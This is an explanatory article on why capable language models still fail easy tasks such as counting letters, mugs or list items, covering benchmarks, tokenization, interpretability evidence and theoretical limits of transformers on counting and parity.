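# Why AI models keep failing tasks that people find easy, and what the failures reveal

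## What counts as a lasting easy failure, and how models read and answer

Large language models are programs that write text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from everything before it. They power assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and most of the leading ones also accept images. Their abilities are uneven in ways people find hard to anticipate. For example, models that can help prove a famous theorem may still miscount the cups in a picture.

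An example of each appeared in November 2026. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that he made it with Claude, Anthropic's model, and that it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). On November 24, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presented a set of elementary questions that leading models sometimes get wrong. In one, the task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count the ones in front that have no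 steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies got it wrong.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models. Alpöge steered Claude through months of repeated work, with a proof checker to catch bad steps, while a model answers the mug question once and nobody checks the answer. Still, models of this generation do not count mugs reliably, even though someone who had seen the proof might expect them to.

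In September 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues called this unevenness a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that AI can do some tasks but not others that look equally hard to a person. Their evidence was an experiment with 758 management consultants, which Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) recounts. On product-innovation tasks, consultants with access to GPT-4 worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their output about 32% higher. On a brand-strategy case whose key clue was in interview notes, 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also got a short lesson in prompting it. In July 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy came up with the term "jagged intelligence", using the example of a model that could not tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger.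 Mollick pointed him to the earlier paper, and Karpathy acknowledged that he might have come across it, according to O'Toole's *Phrase* (2026).

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the same observation in 1988. He wrote that computers reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests with comparative ease, while the perception and mobility of a one-year-old are difficult or impossible to give them. He attributed this to evolution, which has had far longer to refine seeing and walking than abstract thought. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the idea and that it cannot predict what will be hard for AI. Moravec's explanation also fits Karpathy's example poorly, because decimals are too recent for evolution to have refined our ability to use them.

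### Which tasks are easy, and which failures last

An easy failure is a wrong answer by a capable model on a task that most people do correctly without training. "Easy" here means easy for people, and different tasks may be easy for models. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared models with five French speakers on French trivia. On the topics where models did worst, the people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models stayed near chance at every level. The sample is small, but the pattern would make sense if a model's score depends mostly on how much text about a topic was in its training data.

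Calling a task easy for "most people" requires a threshold. *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning from pictures, had 30 adults work through 60 items and counts an item as easy for people if at least 80% of the answers were right. That threshold is high enough that ARC-AGI-2, a set of coloured-grid puzzles often cited as easy for people and hard for AI, would miss it as a whole, though some of its puzzles might pass. Greg Kamradt, president of the foundation behind the puzzles, told Scientific American in *AI's Achilles Heel* that the foundation tested 400 people and the average person scored 66%.

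Kelly and colleagues relied on reviewers' judgement instead. A question had to be simple to explain and solvable with common sense or plain perception, and a failure on it had to look absurd. They also kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This is a sensible way to find failures, but it means that scores on the set don't measure how often models fail easy tasks in general. *HumanSightBench* (2026) adds the useful condition that a model must not be able to answer a visual question from its wording or from general knowledge without looking at the picture.

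Many human baselines also come from small samples. The human baseline for SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning questions in text, is 83.7% and comes from nine participants. Claude Fable scored 81.9%, and nine participants are too few to establish a gap that small. The SimpleBench team has since struck out its statement that people outperform every model.

"Lasting" can also mean different things, and arguments about whether AI has "fixed" something often confuse them. In the narrowest sense, a failure lasts if newer models still get the same question wrong. This is easy to check but is weak evidence either way. Famous questions end up in the training data of later models, often with their answers, so a model can get one right while the underlying weakness remains.

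A failure is more serious if models also fail new questions of the same kind. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six leading models 85 new questions on 17 visual tasks, such as counting tangled loops or connected regions. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved nine questions, and Claude Fable 5 solved three. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks, so a few unlucky pictures are unlikely to explain its low score. Both models have had successors since the July 2026 test.

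A failure can also last in the sense that the model is usually right but not every time. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, separate this kind of instability from decisive failure, and two measures bring it out. A model's pass@4 is the share of questions it gets right in at least one of four attempts, and its pass^4 is the share it gets right in all four. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

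pass@4 = 1 − (1 − p)^4 and pass^4 = p^4.

At p = 0.9 these come to 99.99% and about 66%. The task looks solved to someone who lets the model retry until it succeeds, but someone who needs a correct answer on each of four mornings has roughly a one in three chance of at least one error. The two measures also distinguish models with the same average. A model that is always right on nine questions out of ten and always wrong on the tenth scores 90% on both. Kelly and colleagues found a clear gap between the two measures even in the best models of late 2026, so many easy failures now come from models answering the same question inconsistently.

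### From a question to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Karpathy's example shows how a transformer works if it is rephrased as a yes-or-no question: "Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?" The right answer is "No".

A program first cuts the question into tokens, the units of text the model reads, which are often pieces of words rather than letters. A common split of "9.11" is "9", "." and "11". For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a vector of several thousand numbers learned in training. The embedding of "11" is the same in "9.11", "11 apples" and "September 11", so it doesn't indicate that the digits in "9.11" follow a decimal point.

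That information has to come from the layers. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the embedding. A model has dozens of layers, and each one adds two results to this vector:

x ← x + attention(x and the vectors before it)
x ← x + MLP(x)

Attention gathers information from other positions as a weighted average. The model computes a "query" vector q for the current position, and a "key" k and a "value" v for that position and every earlier one. It scores how well the query matches each key as q·k/√d, where d is the number of entries in each of these two vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the model adds the weighted average of the values to the residual stream. The vector at "11" can thus receive the information that a "9" and a point come before it, and the vector at the question mark can receive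 information from both numbers. The MLP block then transforms each position's vector separately. For instance, it might turn "11 after a decimal point" into something like "a little over a tenth".

After the last layer, the output head multiplies the final vector at the last position by a large matrix, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the program usually picks the next token at random, weighted by those probabilities. This is one reason a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. If "No" has a probability of 0.9, about one answer in ten will be something else. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

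A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in a row before it must produce a token. Chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, partly gets around this limit. For example, a model comparing 9.9 with 9.11 can first write that 9.9 equals 9.90. That line becomes part of its input, and comparing 90 with 11 then takes far fewer steps.

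A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, also needs a vision encoder, which cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector. One widely used open encoder divides a 336-by-336-pixel picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, giving a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches. The encoder is usually a transformer itself, so its layers mix information between patches. The model then converts the encoder's output into vectors of the same length as the token embeddings and places them in the sequence with the words of the question. A wisp of steam over a mug may cover a few pale pixels on the border between two patches. If the encoder's vectors do not preserve it, the later layers cannot recover it unless the system can crop and enlarge the picture and encode it again.

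### Tools for looking inside

Anyone can grade a model's answers, but researchers with access to its internal vectors can also check how far the right answer got in the model's processing. They mostly use four tools for this.

A linear probe is a linear model that researchers train to read a quantity from a network's internal vectors. For example, they could collect the vector at the question mark for thousands of number pairs and train a probe to predict from it which number is larger. If the probe is right on new pairs, including pairs the model gets wrong, the vector contains that information, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

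With the logit lens, researchers apply a model's output head to a middle layer to see which answer ranks highest at that point. In a 32-layer model, they might find "No" ahead at layer 20 and "Yes" ahead at the end, which suggests that something in the last 12 layers reversed the result. Gibberish at layer 10 does not show that the answer is missing there, because middle layers may hold it in a form that the output head can't decode.

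Ablation means switching off a component to see whether a behaviour depends on it. Researchers might replace the output of one part of an attention block with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and find that the model can no longer compare decimals. That would show that the comparison depends on this part, but not what the part does. If the model can still compare decimals, the part may still normally contribute, because other components can sometimes take over.

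Activation patching copies a vector from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model wrongly answers "Yes" to "Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?" but correctly answers "No" when the second number is written as 9.90. Researchers choose a layer and replace the vector at the final "9" in the failed run with the vector at the final "90" in the successful one. If the answer changes to "No", the difference between those two vectors is enough to change the model's answer. This is stronger causal evidence than a probe gives, but it covers only this pair of questions and doesn't explain how the difference arose.

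### Four places where an answer can go wrong

The cases that follow, from counting letters to understanding "not", can be sorted by where the answer goes wrong.

In an encoding failure, the needed information never enters the model's internal vectors. The lost wisp of steam would be an example. In a computation failure, the information is there, but the model cannot work out the answer from it in the steps it has. For example, the vectors hold every digit of 9.11 and 9.9, but no layer compares the tenths. Chain of thought often repairs a computation failure but does little for an encoding failure, because more steps cannot supply information the vectors lack.

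In a readout failure, the correct answer can be decoded inside the model but does not reach the output, as when "No" leads at layer 20 but the model outputs "Yes". The remaining cause is prior override, where the model gives the usual answer from its training data instead of the answer to the question it was asked. Software versions offer a possible example, since version 9.11 comes after version 9.9 and the web contains a lot of text about software. A model that has learned this pattern could answer "Yes" when asked whether 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Prior override tends to produce the same familiar wrong answer, whereas a model that lacks information should give more varied guesses.

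These causes can overlap. A single error can be both a prior override, which describes the wrong answer the model gave, and a readout failure, which describes what happened to the right one. For example, the model may compare the decimals correctly but then answer out of habit, as if they were version numbers. A model may also fall back on the usual answer because its vectors don't contain the information needed for a better one, in which case the error began in encoding.

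A model's written steps can narrow down where it went wrong. *Do You See Me* (2025) includes a puzzle about counting the black dots at the top left of certain boxes. The model added its tallies correctly, 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 7, but it had misread the picture, and the right answer was four. When models wrote out their derivations for *StateSight*, the largest group of errors also came from misreading or wrongly reconstructing the image, ahead of errors in the reasoning approach. Both results point to an early error in reading the image, but they don't show whether the vision encoder lost details such as the dots or the later layers failed to use vectors that still held them. Written steps also do not always match the computation that produced the answer, so researchers have to probe the encoder's vectors directly to find out.

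## Counting the letters in a word

"How many r's are in strawberry?" became a popular test for chatbots in mid-2024 because many of them answered two instead of three. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), a post on a linguistics blog, collected some of that summer's conversations. In one, published by the magazine Inc, the user spelled the word out and pointed to each r, but ChatGPT kept answering two. The novelist John Scalzi complained that a chatbot could accept a correction and then give the wrong number again later in the same conversation. Most models of that generation miscounted letters about half the time, according to Yank-Jacobs's *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (2026).

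Newer models often count the r's in "strawberry" correctly, but that may be because the question is famous. Cambridge Mathematics' *Can AI really do maths or is it just guessing cleverly* notes that some of them get it right and then fail when someone misspells the word on purpose. Less famous examples also still cause errors. In May 2026, Google's AI Overview, the generated answer at the top of its search results, stated that "Google" contains two P's. In PC Gamer's *'There are two 'P's in the word Google'*, the reporter got the same answer and then asked how many R's are in "enigmatic". The AI Overview answered one, then spelled the word correctly, without an R. Google said it was working on a fix. In June, ChatGPT failed when Yank-Jacobs asked it to count the N's in the days of the week. There are three, in Monday, Wednesday and Sunday.

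### Fast answers and reasoning models

How well a model counts letters depends heavily on how much it writes before it answers. In a fast answer, the number is one of the first tokens, so the model has to compute it in very few passes through its layers. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought first. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Its code name was Strawberry, but Noam Brown of OpenAI, whom the programmer Simon Willison quotes, says that the company picked a random word and the match with the meme was a coincidence.

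Fast answers are often right but not reliable. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) asked seven non-reasoning models how often a given letter occurs in strings of 4 to 10 characters. GPT-4o was right 89% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 62%, and the average was 77%.

The cleanest way to measure the effect of reasoning is to switch it on and off in the same model. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) did this with a 27-billion-parameter model on 15 kinds of task involving Chinese characters, such as counting them or finding the one at a given position. Reasoning raised the average score from 54.4% to 87.8%. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked open-weight models how many letters a word has in total. On English words of six or more tokens, accuracy was 46% without reasoning and 75% with it, although the two figures come from partly different sets of models.

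Asking a reasoning model for a quick answer doesn't stop it from reasoning. In *The First Impression Problem* (2025), models told to reply with a single number still went through their usual chain of thought, and the instruction changed only the format of the final answer. People comparing results on whether AI can count letters may therefore be describing quite different procedures, even if they typed the same question.

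### The tokenization account

The usual explanation for these errors is that models read tokens rather than letters. In PC Gamer's article, the computer scientist Matthew Guzdial gives a strong version of this explanation, saying that a model has an encoding of what "the" means but "does not know about 'T' 'H' 'E.'"

"Strawberry" shows what the problem would be. According to Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, GPT-4's tokenizer splits the word, when no space comes before it, into "str", "aw" and "berry". These contain one, zero and two r's. The model receives only an arbitrary number for each token, which has nothing to do with its spelling. To count the r's in a single pass, it must

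1. have learned in training how many r's each of these tokens contains,
2. bring those counts, and not the counts for s or b, to the position where it will write the answer, and
3. add them: 1 + 0 + 2 = 3.

A model that had learned that "berry" contains the letter r, but not that it contains two, could count the r's in "strawberry" as 1 + 0 + 1 and get the notorious answer of two. *The First Impression Problem* used this kind of confusion to make a hard test. Each of its 10,000 words contains the target letter at least three times. Each also has at least one doubled letter, because a tokenizer may merge the pair into one token. "Strawberry" meets both conditions.

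The split also depends on the tokenizer and the surrounding text. Yank-Jacobs gives "st", "raw" and "berry", so the sum of the r's would be 0 + 1 + 2. Rabe and colleagues list variants of "strawberry" with capitals, spaces and punctuation, for which GPT-4's tokenizer uses 22 different tokens. "Apple" has 11 entries in the same vocabulary. A model has to learn the spelling of each token separately, from text that rarely spells words out.

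Yank-Jacobs doubts this account because "strawberry" is a common word, and its pieces should be familiar to a model however a tokenizer cuts it. But a model can learn how people use a word from millions of sentences without learning how it is spelled. *Byte Language Models* (2026) offers good evidence that familiarity doesn't determine whether a model can spell a word. Its five models with ordinary tokens spelled only 52% to 82% of real words correctly, but about 99% of random strings. Tokenizers have no long entries for random strings, so they cut the strings into small pieces, and the model can nearly copy the letters from its input.

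Larni and colleagues found a similar pattern after matching random strings to English words by length. The English words averaged 3.2 characters per token, and the random strings 1.9. Of 197 comparisons, 25 showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those.

Tokenization explains errors in counting a particular letter less well. Uzan and Pinter found that accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of tokens (−0.05 on average), but fell as the string got longer (−0.21) and as the true count rose (−0.31). Tokenization had a clearer effect when models were asked where a letter first or last occurs. Accuracy on those questions fell as the token containing the letter got longer, with correlations of −0.23 for the first occurrence and −0.15 for the last.

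String length also complicates one of Larni and colleagues' results. Without reasoning, accuracy fell from 98% on one-token English words to 46% on words of six or more tokens, and they attribute the drop to tokenization. But words with more tokens are also longer, and larger counts may be harder to get right.

### What probes find inside the models

A probe can recover letter counts from a model's vectors only if the model has information about the letters in its tokens. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes could recover these counts from 12 open-weight models. They used two sizes each of Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (3 and 7 billion) and Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion), with and without the extra training that makes a model follow instructions.

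The first test measured how well the models count by having them complete sentences such as "The number of p's in apple is". Only the next token counted as the answer, so the models could not write out any reasoning first. The answers to the 10,000 questions were split equally among 1, 2 and 3, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 33%. The models scored close to that. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered 1, and Llama spread its answers almost evenly over the three numbers.

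This balance matters when comparing the result with Uzan and Pinter's much higher scores, because most letters that occur in a word occur only once, so a model that tends to answer 1 does well on a natural sample of questions. That may be why the small Mistral-7B (72%) beat Llama-3.3-70B (62%) in their test. Of the seven models, Mistral-7B also had the strongest tendency to fail as the true count rose.

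Datta and colleagues then trained a linear probe for each letter and each layer to predict the count from the model's vectors. No word or token used to train a probe appeared in its test, which prevents the probe from memorising spellings. They read the vectors at three places:

- At single tokens, where the probe predicts how many times the letter occurs in that token, accuracy was above 90% in the early layers.
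- At the last token of the word, where the probe has to give the total for the whole word, it was above 80%.
- At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, it stayed below 80%.

The comparison of all three places comes from Qwen2.5-3B, but accuracy at the word's last token was above 80% in most layers of every model. The counts could be decoded even when the model answered incorrectly.

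So Guzdial's version of the tokenization account is too strong. These models do have information about the letters in their tokens, and they combine at least some of it across a word. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) also supports this. It fine-tuned GPT-4o on words labelled with their number of r's, and the model then made fewer errors counting r's, a's and m's. Counts of r's don't show where the a's are, so GPT-4o must already have had some of that information, and the training seems to have taught it to use it.

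The probes don't quite support the further claim by Datta and colleagues that models frequently compute the correct answer internally. A probe learns from thousands of labelled words, and it may add up pieces of information that the model never adds up. In that case the model has a computation failure rather than a readout failure. The averages also include rare letters such as q, for which the probe may only need to distinguish zero occurrences from one.

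### What happens in the last layers

To see where the right answer loses out, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about 100 questions that each model had got wrong. At each layer they computed the gap

Δp = P(the model's answer) − P(the correct answer).

The gap widened in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30%. The estimated drops in the correct answer's probability were about 4% from the MLP block of the second-to-last layer, 9% from the attention heads of the last layer, and 8% from the last MLP block. (An attention head is one of several parts of an attention block that work in parallel.) In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the effect, about 7.5%, came from the last MLP block. The results varied a lot from question to question.

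Activation patching gave some support. The researchers paired a prompt with a version that changed the word or the letter, such as "The number of a's in apple is" and "The number of p's in apple is". They scored each component by how far patching it moved the altered run back towards the original answer, where 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery. One attention head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B scored between −0.10 and −0.15, so patching it made the result worse. No single head stood out as carrying letter counts to the end of the prompt. Small positive effects were scattered over many layers, which fits the lower probe accuracy there.

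The late components may only be promoting the model's usual answer, rather than suppressing the correct one as the paper describes. When a model gets a question wrong, the wrong answer must score highest at the end, and Qwen's wrong answer was nearly always 1. A last layer that pushed up "1" regardless of the question would make the correct answer less likely in this sample but more likely on questions where the answer is 1, which would be a case of prior override. Running the same analysis on questions whose answer is 1 could distinguish the two explanations. So could ablating the late components to see whether the model then gives the correct count, which Datta and colleagues did not do.

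### Whether larger models do better

Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did no better than those with 2 to 3 billion. They had the same habitual answers and the same pattern in their last layers. Training to follow instructions changed the habit in most models, which then alternated between answering 1 and 2, but accuracy reached only about 40%. Datta and colleagues conclude that the problem is structural and that making models larger won't remove it.

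That conclusion is broader than its evidence, which covers only a fourfold increase in size among models from 2024. Larni and colleagues tested three sizes of the newer Qwen3.5 without reasoning, and accuracy rose from 70% at 2 billion parameters to 88% at 9 billion and 96% at 27 billion. Their task was easier, however, because the prompt included four solved examples and asked for the total number of letters in a word. Each token has a fixed length, so the model doesn't need to work out how often a particular letter appears in it. Scale seems to help with some letter tasks, and it may help with counting r's at sizes that Datta and colleagues didn't test. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) uses letter counting to check whether a "high reasoning" setting really changes how models work. It cites two earlier papers for the view that explicit reasoning,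 rather than scale or fine-tuning, is the reliable fix.

### Why spelling the word out helps

When a model writes "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y", each letter usually becomes its own token. The model no longer has to recall which letters "berry" contains, because its two r's now appear separately in the input, and each r in the list typically has the same token. The model can then mark each r and keep a running tally in writing, instead of counting them all in one pass.

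In *TASE* (2025), GPT-3.5 failed to count the p's in "rope-a-dope polyposis all-optical" when it answered directly. When told to think step by step, it found two in the first word, two in the second and one in the third, and correctly answered five. Counting word by word was enough, so it didn't need to go letter by letter. The rise from 54.4% to 87.8% in *One Byte, One Token* is the best measure of how much reasoning can add, though it reflects everything the model wrote, not only the spelling.

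Spelling out a word helps a model count its letters only if the spelling comes before the answer. In PC Gamer's "enigmatic" example, the AI Overview gave its count first and spelled the word afterwards, so the spelling could not affect the count. The model also has to spell correctly. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) studied how models turn a single token into letters, and used models of about 7 billion parameters because those of around 3 billion made too many mistakes. Datta and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter models held fairly accurate letter counts, so a model may have approximate information about a token's letters without being able to list them in order.

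A model can get the answer wrong even when the word is spelled out correctly, as the Inc writer found when ChatGPT ignored the spelled-out letters of "strawberry". Reasoning can also lower accuracy. Larni and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B four examples in the prompt and asked it whether strings read the same backwards. It was right 95% of the time without reasoning and 89% with it.

### Models that read letters directly

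If tokens were the only reason models miscount letters, models that don't use tokens should not have this problem. Some experimental models instead read bytes, the small units computers use to store text. An ordinary English letter takes one byte, so these models receive each letter separately.

Byte models are much better at spelling than models with ordinary tokens. The byte models in *Byte Language Models* spelled both real words and random strings almost perfectly. The gap was smaller in *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025), where a byte model scored 97.3% and a model with ordinary tokens scored 91.5%. But the byte model was worse at telling whether a word contains a given letter, scoring 60% against the token model's 67%, where guessing gives 50%. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) compared several designs on a wider set of spelling and letter-editing tasks, and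 the model that worked on bytes throughout scored highest, by about 5%.

A model doesn't learn to use letters just by having access to them. *Bolmo* (2025), which converted the open model Olmo 3 into a byte-level model, added exercises in spelling, reversing and editing words to the training data. It found that the model would not pick up this knowledge in its short training run without the exercises, which made up only about 0.04% of the data.

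Rabe and colleagues tried a compromise that keeps the tokens but adds their spelling to the embedding. They give each of the 256 possible bytes a vector of its own, rotate it according to the letter's position in the token, and add up the vectors for the first 16 bytes. The new embedding is the average of this sum, suitably scaled, and the usual token embedding:

e = ½ (e_token + e_letters).

The vector for "berry" thus includes two contributions from r. Adding this letter information to a model of about 800 million parameters raised its accuracy at counting a letter from 12.6% to 27.4%, and the model completed a sentence about the r's in "strawberry" with 3, where the ordinary version had 2. Accuracy at naming the letter in a given position rose from 10.3% to 16.2%. Neither version reversed any word correctly, and both tended to write the word forwards. The lack of letter information therefore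 explains some of the counting errors, but the model that had it still got most counts wrong.

*One Byte, One Token* found the same in a far larger model. Converting a 27-billion-parameter model to read bytes raised its score on the Chinese character tasks from 54.4% to 64.0% without reasoning. That gain is less than a third of what reasoning added to the original model, and with reasoning the two versions scored almost the same, 87.8% and 89.1%. The byte version also had to process longer sequences and lost some of its knowledge about Chinese characters. On the tasks that involve counting, position or reversal, the original scored between 6% and 23% without reasoning, and the byte version between 25% and 37%. Chinese is a hard case for bytes because a character usually takes three of them. Still, the byte version could not count reliably, even though it was nearly perfect at inserting, deleting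 and replacing whole words.

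## Counting the items in a list: what the architecture allows

Byte models receive each letter separately but still miscount letters, so part of the difficulty must lie in counting itself. Lists of simple items test this more cleanly because counting them requires no knowledge of spelling. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) studies the query-count task, in which a transformer reads a list of n tokens and has to report how many times the last token occurs in the whole list. For the list a a b a c a, the answer is four.

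An ordinary program would count the items in a list with a loop and a counter. A transformer has no loop within a single pass, and its attention layers compute weighted averages rather than sums. Yehudai and colleagues describe two ways a transformer can still count, both of which become harder as lists get longer or more varied.

### Adding up the token vectors

One solution builds a histogram, a tally of everything in the list:

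1. Each token gets an embedding at right angles to all the others, such as (1, 0, 0) for a, (0, 1, 0) for b and (0, 0, 1) for c.
2. An attention head gives all six positions equal weight, so its output is the average of their vectors, (4/6, 1/6, 1/6).
3. The MLP block multiplies this by the length of the list, which gives (4, 1, 1), and keeps only the entry for the last token, which is 4.

The third step requires the length of the list. Without any information about positions, a transformer gives the same output for a a b a c a as for the same list written twice, because the average doesn't change. But the number of a's goes from four to eight. A transformer can still compute the proportion of a's without the length, since it is two thirds in both lists.

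The histogram also needs enough room. A space with d dimensions holds at most d vectors at right angles to each other, so the embedding dimension d must be at least the vocabulary size m. (The version with a single attention head uses twice as many dimensions, to carry the last token along with the tally.) Suppose the three tokens have to share a plane. The best arrangement is three vectors of length one at 120 degrees to each other, and the dot product of any two of them is −0.5. The reading for a is the dot product of its vector with the sum of all the vectors in the list, so b and c now interfere with it:

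4 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 3.

In this example, a model with access to the list's length could correct the error, because every item other than *a* subtracts exactly 0.5. When many tokens share few dimensions, the overlaps differ from pair to pair, so the correction depends on which other items are in the list.

Yehudai and colleagues show that if m is at least 2d, some pair of tokens must overlap by at least 1/√(2d − 1). For d = 4,096, the width of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this minimum is only about 0.011. A list with 50 copies of each token in the pair would then give a reading of about 50.55 or 49.45 instead of 50, just enough to round to the wrong number. On most lists of that length, the error would be smaller. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2025) make the same point more generally in *Counting in Small Transformers*. Because counts are whole numbers, vectors nearly at right angles are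 often good enough. The condition d ≥ m is therefore not a sharp limit on what a transformer can count.

### A bound that doesn't depend on the method

A histogram is only one method, so its failure doesn't show that every method fails. Yehudai and colleagues also give a more general argument. Take the two tokens u and v whose embeddings are closest together, at a distance ε. One list consists of n copies of u, and the other has v in half of the positions and ends in u. The correct counts of u are n and n/2, but the two lists look similar to the network. If its output changes by at most K times the distance between two inputs, its errors on the two lists must add up to at least

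n/2 − K ε √(n/2), where ε ≤ 2R / (m^(1/d) − 1),

and R is the greatest length of an embedding. (The original proof is for a related task, reporting how often the most frequent item occurs, but the same two lists work here.)

For a fixed d, m^(1/d) grows with m, so a larger vocabulary forces some pair of tokens closer together, and the guaranteed error rises towards n/2. At realistic sizes, however, the formula for ε barely constrains the gap between tokens. With d = 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, m^(1/d) is about 1.003, so the formula allows a gap of roughly 700R between the closest tokens, even though two vectors of length R can be at most 2R apart.

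Yehudai and colleagues prove a stronger result for the most-frequent-item task. In a one-layer transformer, the product of the dimension per head, the number of heads and the bits of numerical precision must grow in proportion to m or n, whichever is smaller, however large the MLP block is. In the proof, two people each hold half of the list. They can compute the attention layer's output together by exchanging a number of bits proportional to that product. From the output, they could tell whether their halves have an item in common, and a classical theorem shows that this can require exchanging at least n bits.

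### Attending only to the matching items

The other solution to the query-count task works even when d is much smaller than m. The last token attends only to tokens identical to itself. In a a b a c a, the four a's share the attention equally, so each gets a weight of 1/4. The last position has a unique marker, so the model can read off that position's weight. The MLP block then has to turn 1/4 into 4.

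This inversion is simple for small counts because the weights are far apart, such as 0.25 for four items and 0.20 for five. For 100 and 101 items they are 0.0100 and about 0.0099, a difference of roughly 0.0001, and the MLP must still produce answers that differ by one. ReLU neurons output zero up to a threshold and then rise in a straight line, so an MLP built from them can only compute functions made of straight pieces. Near zero the curve 1/x is so steep and bends so much that one straight piece gives the right rounded answer for only a few counts in a row. Yehudai and colleagues prove that an MLP with one hidden layer therefore needs a number of neurons proportional to n, and their own construction uses about 4n. More layers would reduce the number of neurons, but the depth would still have to grow with the logarithm of n.

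This result assumes that the network outputs the count as a number. A language model's output layer instead scores "4" and "5" separately. Behrens and colleagues use this kind of output in a variant of the task where the network gives, at every position, the count of the item there. They add a special token at the start of the list, and the share of attention this token receives depends on how many items match. A single hidden neuron can then be enough, because the output layer scores each count separately.

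Large counts still lie close together. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer model that counts spaces in a text where all letters look the same, so the vocabulary is not crowded. After n spaces and no letters, the model's vector lies a fraction n/(n + γ) of the way along a line, where γ is the attention weight of an end marker relative to one space. If γ is 10, the points for one and two spaces are 0.076 apart, and those for 100 and 101 spaces are 0.0008 apart. To output the count as a number, the model must stretch these gaps back to equal size, so some of its vectors have to grow in proportion to the length of the longest list. One form of layer normalisation, which rescales vectors between layers, slows this growth. If the model instead gives each count its own score, the vectors can keep a fixed length, but in the paper's constructions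 the margin between the right answer and its neighbours shrinks.

The cause is the softmax, which forces the attention weights to sum to one. Shaffy and colleagues show that attention without the softmax can count exactly, using parameters that don't depend on the length of the list.

### Tests on trained models

Yehudai and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers with embedding dimensions d from 8 to 128. For each d, they found the vocabulary size m at which accuracy fell below 80%, and this threshold rose roughly in line with d. They interpret this as a phase transition at d = m, but the threshold could rise the same way if accuracy declined gradually. The lists also got longer as the vocabulary grew, because each item had to occur ten times on average, so length may account for part of the decline.

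Their test of Google's Gemini 1.5 separates the two effects. The model's average error rose with the number of different items in the list. Its errors were smaller on lists of the same length with only two different items. In both cases, the item to count was expected to appear ten times. Variety itself therefore seems to cause some of the error, as the histogram account predicts, though the test doesn't show that Gemini was using a histogram.

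In a later version of the paper, small transformers failed completely at counting tokens that had not occurred in training. The embeddings of those tokens had never been trained, so they were just noise to the rest of the network. When Yehudai and colleagues replaced the learned embeddings with fixed random vectors, the models could also count unfamiliar tokens, because the vectors for those tokens were now of the same kind as the ones seen in training.

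### Odd or even

A model that can count exactly can also tell whether a count is odd or even. In the parity task, a model reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports only whether the number of 1s is odd. Changing any single symbol flips the answer, which makes the task especially hard for a mechanism that averages.

In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proved that if a transformer's parameters stay fixed, changing one symbol in a string of n symbols changes the model's final vector by at most a constant divided by n. If attention is spread evenly over 1,000 symbols, for instance, each has a weight of 0.001. Changing one 0 to a 1 switches the number of 1s between odd and even but barely changes the final vector for a long string, so the model's predictions of whether the number is odd or even approach chance as strings get longer.

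Layer normalisation can overcome this problem because it can magnify a tiny difference. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak used it to build a two-layer transformer by hand that computes parity at every length. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) has since proved that two layers is the minimum. The proof uses average sensitivity, the number of positions where changing the symbol flips the answer, averaged over all strings of length n. For parity this is n, but for a one-layer transformer it can grow only about as fast as √n, apart from logarithmic factors. That is enough to decide whether most of the symbols are 1s, since a single change affects that answer only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal. The paper also gives a four-layer construction for parity that needs no layer normalisation and works with ordinary softmax attention.

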